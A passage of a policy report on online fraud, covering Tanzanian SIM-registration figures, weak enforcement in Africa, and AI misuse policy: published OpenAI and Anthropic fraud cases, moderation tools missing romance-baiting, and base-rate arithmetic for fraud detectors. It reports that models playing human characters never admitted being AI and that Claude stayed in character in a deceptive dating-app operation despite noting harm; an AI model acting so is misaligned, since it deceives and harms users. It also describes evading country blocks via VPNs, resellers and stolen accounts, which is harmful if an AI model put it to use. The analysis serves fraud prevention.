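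The same INTERPOL assessment reports that fraud attempts in Tanzania fell by 19 per cent in 2025, after stricter enforcement of SIM registration. The figure comes from the Tanzania Communications Regulatory Authority. But Daily News' *Mobile money scam attempts decline as ‘Sitapeliki’ campaign bears fruit* mainly credits a public awareness campaign, along with closer regulation and better security at the phone companies. The headline of the article that INTERPOL cites also mentions awareness and reporting, but not registration.

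Older and newer figures can be used to check the claim. The 2022–2023 figures come from Digital Watch's *Fraud incidents decrease in Tanzania, but SIM card scams remain a major concern*, the 2024 figures from Daily News' *Online fraud down by 28pc as measures intensified* (2024), and the 2026 figures from The Citizen's *TCRA steps up fight against mobile fraud in Morogoro*. The 2024 and 2025 articles name only the month, but their figures are probably quarterly totals like the others.

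| Quarter ending | Reported fraud attempts in Tanzania |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 12,603 |
| March 2023 | 12,044 |
| June 2024 | 22,267 |
| September 2024 | 16,069 |
| March 2025 | 17,152 |
| June 2025 | 13,837 |
| March 2026 | 9,816 |
| June 2026 | 7,334 |

Tanzania was already registering SIM cards with fingerprints by March 2023, yet reported fraud attempts rose by 85 per cent over the next 15 months. They then fell by two-thirds in two years. Registration alone cannot explain both the rise and the fall, although stricter enforcement may have contributed to the fall. The regulator also asked people to report suspicious numbers by free text message, which should have increased the number of reports, so a real fall in attempts is plausible. But people may have tired of reporting, or fraudsters may have switched to apps that the regulator does not monitor.

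Registration also does not stop criminals who take over somebody else's number. In a SIM swap, a thief persuades the phone company to move a victim's number to a new card and then empties the victim's mobile wallet, while the number remains correctly registered. INTERPOL reports that such fraud rose by 327 per cent in Kenya in 2025, involving more than 123,000 fraudulent SIM cards and the theft of about $3.8 million. Criminals can also break into a phone company's systems, as six people arrested in Nigeria during Red Card 2.0 allegedly did with stolen staff logins.

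A national register of phone users gives thieves a valuable database to steal. A breach at Namibia's national phone company exposed about 500,000 personal and financial records. A register can also help a government identify an anonymous critic and cut off poor people who have no identity papers. Registration would probably help only against fraud that uses local numbers. It would have been little obstacle to Chui's team in Antananarivo, which met Americans on dating sites. In a country where most fraud goes through mobile money, registration is worth having to trace suspects, but a strict check before a phone company moves a number to a new SIM card would probably prevent more theft.

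### Means and will

INTERPOL's account of the obstacles in Africa covers laws, budgets, equipment, training and cooperation, but not bribery. It surveyed police and other officials, who have more reason to ask for equipment than to tell an international body that a colleague takes bribes, so the survey probably overstates how much of the problem is a lack of resources. Lucente cites the Africa Organised Crime Index 2025, which rates the influence of criminals inside the state as severe in 48 per cent of African countries. The index relies on expert judgement and covers all organised crime, so it does not show that officials in those countries protect fraud.

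Police do lack the means to pursue small local frauds. The nurse's case can fail at any of five steps before it reaches court, even if everyone involved is honest. Large compounds are hard to miss, and they keep operating more because they are protected than because police lack tools, although police still need forensic evidence to convict the people inside.

Some of the shortage comes from a lack of political will. Of the countries INTERPOL surveyed, 83 per cent have a dedicated cybercrime law, and 17 countries passed or changed such laws in 2025. The Stimson Center's review of scam laws concludes that the main problem is weak implementation and enforcement, not a lack of laws. Signing a treaty also takes little commitment. Cambodia and Laos, both home to large scam compounds, signed the UN Convention on the first day it was open for signature.

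Several useful changes would cost little and need no large unit or new software. A law could let police freeze an account for a few days while they ask a judge for an order, and a court could set a deadline for deciding requests for phone records. Countries that belong to the Budapest Convention could staff their contact points at night with someone who knows the procedure, and countries that have not joined could apply. Emergency freezes need a quick right of appeal so that officials cannot use them against opponents or to extort honest businesses.

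Investigative tools can be expensive, and foreign donors already pay for some of them. Britain's foreign ministry funds INTERPOL's African cybercrime programme, which held its first workshop on extracting evidence from phones in December 2025, in Harare. Donors could ask each country they equip to publish how many people its courts convict of running large scam centres. If a country has the tools and its police keep raiding these centres, but its courts still convict only low-ranking workers after several years, more equipment is unlikely to help.

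## What the evidence means for AI misuse policy

Online fraud depends on companies far from where it is run. AI developers, social platforms, banks and cryptocurrency issuers can refuse to serve a syndicate even when local police protect it. Which of these companies should act first depends partly on which view of where fraud is run from is right.

### What supporters of each view would do

Pressure on launderers would probably keep out more beginners than pressure on chatbots, because beginners find laundering harder to buy than anything else. AI has so far done little for novices on criminal forums, and most of the fraudsters whom AI companies have described worked for established operations. This weakens the case for making the tools harder to get, as supporters of the access view would. For AI, that could mean identity checks, limits on new accounts or closer monitoring of users in places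 where fraud seems to be starting.

Supporters of the protection view would mostly leave the tools alone and target the people who sell protection, through sanctions, seizures and prosecutions. AI companies could still help by providing evidence. In the Poipet case, OpenAI found that some users kept records of workers' debts, salary deductions and fines, and that some conversations mentioned apparent detention and escape attempts. Such records could help a prosecutor establish who ran the site and which of the people inside were captives. OpenAI shared indicators from the case with the authorities.

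Supporters of the automation view would prepare for fraud run without compounds. Police would then have no dormitories to raid and few trafficking survivors to interview about the business. Investigators would have to follow accounts, phones and payments instead, and private companies hold most of those records.

A tougher AI policy could also lead fraud companies to keep using captives. If an AI agent costs a company $300 a month, and bans and replacement accounts add another $200, the agent costs more than the $417 a month worked out earlier for an unpaid captive. The effect is probably small compared with the takings from a successful fraud, but it is a reason to combine restrictions on AI with pressure on the compounds themselves.

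### Fraud cases the AI companies have published

The table lists fraud operations that OpenAI and Anthropic described between February 2025 and September 2026. OpenAI published all but the last.

| Published | Operation | Run from | Lead or related finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Task scam in Urdu and English | Cambodia | Tip from Meta |
| February 2025 | Romance-baiting, partly in Japanese | Cambodia | Meta found related activity |
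| June 2025 | Task scam in six languages | Cambodia | Scam text sent to an OpenAI investigator |
| October 2025 | Several scams, mostly fake investments | Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria | In one case, a scam text sent to an investigator |
| February 2026 | Fake dating agency | Cambodia | Not stated |
| February 2026 | Fake law firms | Cambodia | Not stated |
| July 2026 | Romance, investment, gambling and police impersonation | Poipet, Cambodia | Lead from WhatsApp |
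| September 2026 | Dating apps with AI profiles | China | Not stated |

Cambodia appears in all seven of the table's OpenAI rows, perhaps partly because tips and bulk texts tend to expose large operations. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) mentions lone fraudsters but includes no case study of one. Nigeria, the only African country in the table, was an established origin long before AI, so these cases show no new origin, though they don't rule one out.

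Two cases from February 2026 show how differently Cambodian operations can use the same model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes the first, in which scammers bought social media adverts for a dating service aimed at Indonesian men with expensive tastes. A chatbot posing as a receptionist greeted anyone who clicked and sent them to Telegram, where people and software together persuaded them to pay for a series of "tasks". The operation was probably defrauding hundreds of victims a month. In the second case, scammers targeted people who had already lost money to fraud by posing as at least six law firms that recovered stolen money. They used ChatGPT mostly for translation.

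Of the cases published so far, Anthropic's comes closest to the future that the automation view describes. In April 2026 its investigators found that an app studio in China was using Claude to run more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that over 4,700 AI characters talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The studio sought users in the United States and made them buy coins to keep chatting. The apps had about three AI profiles for every real one. The real people were gig workers who made video calls and followed users on social media, which Claude could not do.

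Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in those two weeks, or 169,000 a day. At the 1,000 replies a day assumed earlier for a compound worker, that would take about 170 people. The model held the whole trust-building conversation alone, which is a change from what insiders described to Gressel and colleagues in interviews up to 2025. But people on a dating app want to talk to strangers, and these victims paid small sums for messages. The case does not show that a model can persuade someone who was not looking to talk to strangers to hand over their savings.

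Google and Microsoft publish less about where fraudsters work. Google's *Our latest fraud and scams advisory* describes fraudsters who target victims in Oman, Singapore, India and the United Arab Emirates by posing as police officers or labour ministries, but says only that they are often in other countries. Microsoft stopped $4 billion in attempted fraud over a year and blocked 1.6 million automated sign-up attempts an hour, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Thwarts $4bn in Fraud Attempts*. These figures show how easily criminals can try to open accounts, but not where the criminals are.

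### Closed accounts and returning users

OpenAI describes the accounts it closed in these cases as clusters or networks and gives no numbers. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months. These bans cover every kind of violation, including use from countries where Anthropic does not offer its service, so nobody outside the company can tell how many involved fraud. A reseller who registers thousands of accounts can also raise the total even if no more people are misusing Claude.

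Bans often do not last. OpenAI found that scam centres, especially large ones, very often respond to disruption by changing some of their behaviour and trying to start again. After WhatsApp banned one Cambodian operation's fake investment groups, the operation's staff drafted messages blaming a competitor for false reports. Anthropic does not report that the dating-app studio has returned, but a different operator, which supplied Claude to virus researchers in countries where it is not on sale, regained access within days of a ban.

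Companies could make their AI misuse reports much more useful by publishing a few standard details about each case. The most important are the likely origin, how confident the company is in that judgement, the number of accounts, what led to the discovery, and whether the same people came back. Counts based on these details over several years would show whether fraud that uses AI is still run mainly from Cambodia, provided they separate cases that began with a tip from cases found through random checks.

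### Why friendly messages get past filters

A message asking how someone's night shift went looks equally harmless from a friend or a fraudster. Gressel and colleagues tested whether moderation tools, which developers use to catch harmful text, could still detect romance-baiting. They used a language model to write 250 fictional conversations covering the early stages of the fraud, each lasting seven days with 30 to 50 messages a day. Three experts on the fraud reviewed 40 per cent of the conversations for realism.

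The researchers ran every message through tools from OpenAI, Google and Meta, and counted a conversation as flagged if any tool flagged at least one message in it.

| Conversations | Flagged by Meta's tool | Flagged by OpenAI's tool | Flagged by Google's tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Fake tax demands | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Overpayment fraud in online selling | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
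| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

The tools detected none of the romance-baiting. The researchers read the conversations behind the 18.8 per cent figure and found that every flag was for something unrelated to fraud. OpenAI's tool, for example, mistook an affectionate joke about someone's awkwardness for harassment. Long conversations also give a tool many chances to make a mistake. With about 280 messages in each, a tool that wrongly flagged one message in 1,350 would flag nearly 19 per cent of the conversations.

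Meta's tool detected fake tax demands well because the threats and demands for payment appear in the text. OpenAI's and Google's tools screen mainly for abuse and other harmful speech, so they missed every kind of fraud. Better filters could make quick, threatening frauds harder to write with a commercial model without affecting slow, friendly ones. In romance-baiting, the request for money usually comes from a more senior scammer, so it may never pass through the model.

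Gressel and colleagues had models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play a human character and asked them whether they were AI. They asked each model five versions of the question, 20 times each, and none of the 300 answers identified the model as AI.

The test was limited because a model wrote the conversations and the tools judge one message at a time. An AI company can also look at an account's whole history, payments and links to other accounts. The researchers reported their results to OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic in August 2025, so the companies have also had time to improve. But Anthropic's dating-app case shows that the basic difficulty remained in April 2026. Its investigators found that the studio's set-up looked like an ordinary companion app and that no exchange showed the deception or the charges. In a few of the conversations they sampled, Claude identified the harm in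 its reasoning, including when users mentioned serious illness, but stayed in character.

Gressel and colleagues propose judging how a conversation develops over weeks, for example whether it quickly becomes intimate and then turns to investment. That should work better, at least when one company's model writes the whole conversation, but it requires software to analyse long private conversations, most of them between honest people and the apps they use. Fraudsters can also divide the work between models. The studio used Claude for conversation, a smaller model to suggest replies for its gig workers and a third to edit pictures, so no single AI company could see all of it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) also reports a growing number of groups that seem to use several models.

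### Country blocks, resold access and downloaded models

Even if most known AI-assisted fraud is run from a few countries, companies may not stop it by refusing to serve those countries, because fraudsters there already know how to appear to be elsewhere. Of the 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI, 30 (88 per cent) reported using VPNs to reach ChatGPT.

The dating-app studio shows that a country-level block can be evaded. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, but the studio got access through Chinese resellers who rotated accounts for their customers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a growing trade in pooled accounts and automated registration for several companies' models. Its examples are espionage groups linked to China, but resellers can also serve fraudsters. Britain's cyber agency noted in November 2026 that attackers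 were also using illicitly resold access.

Blocking a whole country from an AI service may even help the people who resell access to it. Most people in China who want Claude presumably have honest reasons, and their demand supports a market in which a fraudster is one customer among many. Anthropic found one reseller's account serving more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Closing such an account cuts off all of them, but they can buy access from another seller.

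Anthropic now requires identity checks when it detects signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and bans accounts that fail. This should raise resellers' costs, because they need a new identity to replace each banned account. The higher price would affect a beginner in a small town more than a syndicate. Resellers can avoid this expense by using stolen accounts, and Anthropic reports that they often use real companies' login credentials.

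Closing accounts doesn't stop fraudsters who run AI models on their own machines. Anyone can download open-weight models, and many of the strongest come from China. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that they had strict instructions to avoid Chinese models, for fear that the Chinese government was watching. That fear makes sense for a chatbot that sends every message to a company in China, but a downloaded model can run without sending anything to its maker. If syndicates realize this, they will lose their main stated reason for staying with American services.

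A syndicate that ran its own AI model would still need computers and someone to maintain them, or a hosting company that does little to check its customers. Strict rules at the American AI companies may therefore be worth having for a while, because they push fraudsters towards weaker or less convenient tools. But the rules would also make fraudsters harder to observe, since OpenAI learned of the Poipet workers' debts only because the operators were typing them into ChatGPT.

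### A detector for 100 million accounts

Suppose an AI company has 100 million accounts, and one in 10,000 belongs to a fraudster. Its detector catches 90 per cent of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the honest ones. It would flag 9,000 of the 10,000 fraudulent accounts, along with about 500,000 honest ones. About 1.8 per cent of the flagged accounts would be fraudulent.

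The company might do better by using the detector only where fraud is common. If one region has a million of the 100 million accounts, and one in 1,000 of the region's accounts is fraudulent, the share of flagged accounts that are fraudulent rises to about 15 per cent. The last column shows the same region if 30 of every 34 fraudsters there use a VPN to appear to be elsewhere.

| | All accounts | One region | Same region, with VPNs |
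|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent accounts that appear there | 10,000 | 1,000 | 118 |
| Fraudulent accounts caught | 9,000 | 900 | 106 |
| Honest accounts flagged | 499,950 | 4,995 | 4,995 |
| Share of flagged accounts that are fraudulent | 1.8% | 15.3% | 2.1% |

Even without VPNs, about 85 per cent of the flagged people in the region are honest, and the company misses the 9,000 fraudulent accounts elsewhere. With VPNs, regional targeting catches 106 fraudulent accounts and is hardly more accurate than checking everybody. Honest people are easier to locate than fraudsters because most of them have no reason to hide where they are.

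Identity checks for everyone in the region would fall even more heavily on honest users. If one in 20 of them had no identity document the company accepted, the checks would shut out about 50,000 people. The loss would be greatest in newly connected countries, where a language model may be the cheapest way to write to a foreign customer or apply for a remote job. Honest online work and fraud attract the same young people, so a regional restriction could push some of them into fraud.

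Restricting access to AI would also remove a defence against fraud. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to run them, and counts millions of scam checks a month. The ratio compares numbers of uses, so it doesn't show whether the money saved exceeds the money stolen. Still, people who have just come online have probably seen few of these tricks before, and have the most to gain from being able to ask whether something is a scam.

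The company can review the accounts it flags instead of banning them all. At five minutes each, reviewing all 509,000 accounts would take about 42,000 hours, or about 22 people working full time for a year. A large company can afford that, although a reviewer who sees only friendly messages may be no better than the software at identifying fraud.

A second check can help far more if it uses different information. If a second test were as accurate as the first but made unrelated mistakes, running it on only the flagged accounts would keep 8,100 of the fraudulent ones and 2,500 of the honest ones, so 76 per cent of those left would be fraudulent. Another filter using the same text would tend to make the same mistakes, so it would improve the result much less. A tip from WhatsApp is so valuable to OpenAI because WhatsApp has data that OpenAI lacks on who contacted whom and which numbers people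 reported.

Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of how often it bans honest users. Holders of the 11.4 million banned accounts filed 398,000 appeals, and the company overturned 42,000 bans. That is about one appeal in ten, but only 0.4 per cent of all bans. Neither number is the true error rate, because honest people may give up without appealing, and resellers with thousands of accounts may appeal in bulk or not at all. Figures for each country would show whether some groups of users unfairly lose their accounts more often than others.

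### Other places to stop a fraud

AI is only one of the things a fraud depends on. The other points where fraud can be disrupted differ in who can act, how much acting costs and how well past action has worked.

| Point of control | Who can act | Main cost | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | Developers and firms that host models | Honest users lose access | Bans interrupt fraud, but operators often return |
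| Social platforms and app stores | Meta, Google, Apple, Telegram | Moderation, lost advertising income, mistakes against honest traders | Bans break up fake groups; nobody has published how much fraud they prevent |
| Rented fraud software | Companies that can sue, and courts | Lawyers' fees | One service closed within hours; others remain on sale |
| Internet providers | SpaceX and national phone companies | Civilians lose service | Compounds in Myanmar found other connections |
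| Banks | The victim's bank and the bank that receives the money | Delayed payments and refunds | Emergency freezes have saved some victims' money |
| Cryptocurrency issuers | Tether and similar companies | Power to freeze money before a trial | Large seizures, after which criminals look for other currencies |

Advertising may be one of the better places to act. OpenAI concluded that targeted adverts seemed to be a key driver of engagement in the Indonesian dating scam, while AI-written content alone did not seem decisive in the cases it examined. An advert also has a buyer and a payment record, so a platform that checked advertisers' identities would have something to investigate. But platforms earn money from the fraudulent adverts they miss, so they have less reason to look for fraud than a bank that has to refund its customers.

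Lawsuits can work quickly against fraud-as-a-service. According to The Next Web's *Google sues suspected Chinese cybercrime ring that used Gemini*, a court order Google obtained against an earlier phishing service, Lighthouse, effectively shut it down within hours of the complaint. Criminals had allegedly used Lighthouse to compromise between 15 million and 100 million payment cards in the United States.

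In June 2026 Google sued another China-based operation, which it calls the Outsider Enterprise. The complaint alleges that members used Gemini to write the code for copies of real websites, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google sues suspected AI scam network*. Google counted more than 9,000 fake sites, and more than 1.59 million web addresses that led to the operation between November 2025 and April 2026. The service cost as little as $88 a week, according to Swift (2026), in *Google brings first US suit over abuse of its AI products*. So Lighthouse's closure did not end the supply of scam software, although customers may have had to find a new seller and learn a new program. Google is also coordinating with the FBI and working with three American phone companies to block scam texts, according to its *How we're combatting AI scams with security, legislation and more*.

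Internet cuts have the weakest record relative to the harm they do, since syndicates in Myanmar could pay for new connections and many villagers could not. Freezing cryptocurrency hurts the syndicates more directly. The US seizure from wallets linked to the Xinbi market was small compared with the market's trade, but a market that depends on deposits suffers if its users fear losing them.

A bank's fraud warnings can be right more often than an AI company's, because the bank can limit its checks to payments among which fraud is more common. Suppose, in another invented example, that a bank examines only large first payments to a cryptocurrency exchange, and that one in 200 is part of a fraud. A detector as accurate as the AI company's would flag 450 fraudulent payments and about 500 honest ones in every 100,000, so 47 per cent of its warnings would be right, compared with 1.8 per cent for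 the AI company. A wrong warning would also do less harm, because the customer would get a phone call and a day's delay instead of losing an account. But a bank can act only at the end of the fraud, when the victim may trust the fraudster more than the bank clerk.

### Duties to prevent and refund scams

Governments have begun to make companies responsible for scams they could have stopped. Britain has gone furthest with banks. Since October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to refund most customers whom a fraudster tricks into making a domestic transfer, up to £85,000 a claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. The receiving firm's share matters most for organised fraud, because it gives banks a reason to find the accounts that launderers borrow or buy.

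This Week in Fintech (2026), an industry newsletter, describes the British scheme as "quietly working", but that may mean only that victims are getting their money back. Showing that the scheme reduces fraud would require evidence that losses fell faster in the payments it covers than in those it leaves out. The scheme also has an important gap for victims of romance-baiting. Those who move savings to a cryptocurrency account in their own name and then send them to a fake investment site usually cannot claim, because the first payment went to their own account and the second was not a bank transfer.

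Singapore introduced a narrower scheme in December 2024. Banks and phone companies must compensate victims of certain phishing scams if they fail to carry out specified duties, such as sending alerts. The scheme excludes payments that victims authorise themselves, so it does not cover most romance-baiting.

Australia and the European Union are extending anti-fraud duties to platforms. A 2025 Australian law lets the government require banks, phone companies and digital platforms to take reasonable steps against scams, with fines of up to about A$50 million. EU negotiators agreed in November 2025 that platforms should repay banks for refunds if the platforms were told about fraudulent content and left it up. That would give platforms a financial reason to remove a fake investment advert the day someone reports it. It could also lead them to take down honest adverts, since a wrong removal costs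 them little.

Swift reports that Google supports Representative Josh Harder's Stop SCAMS Act and other US federal measures. Google has an interest in how such laws divide the costs among platforms, banks and phone companies.

No country has yet published evidence that separates the effect of these duties from everything else that changed at the same time. The duties have one clear advantage over country blocks, because they work the same way whether the fraudster is in Cambodia, Antananarivo or a flat in the victim's own city. They also do not require anyone to guess which view of location is right.

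The main risk of protections such as refund rules is that syndicates will choose other victims, as the Chinese syndicates did when pressure from Beijing made it dangerous to target Chinese victims. If payments from Britain and Australia become harder to steal, people in countries without refund rules become more attractive targets, even if each has less to lose. Many of those countries are newly connected to the internet or contain regions that are. Quick freezes of mobile-money accounts would protect users there sooner than an AI company's filter, which cannot detect fraud conducted by phone or in messages the fraudsters write themselves.
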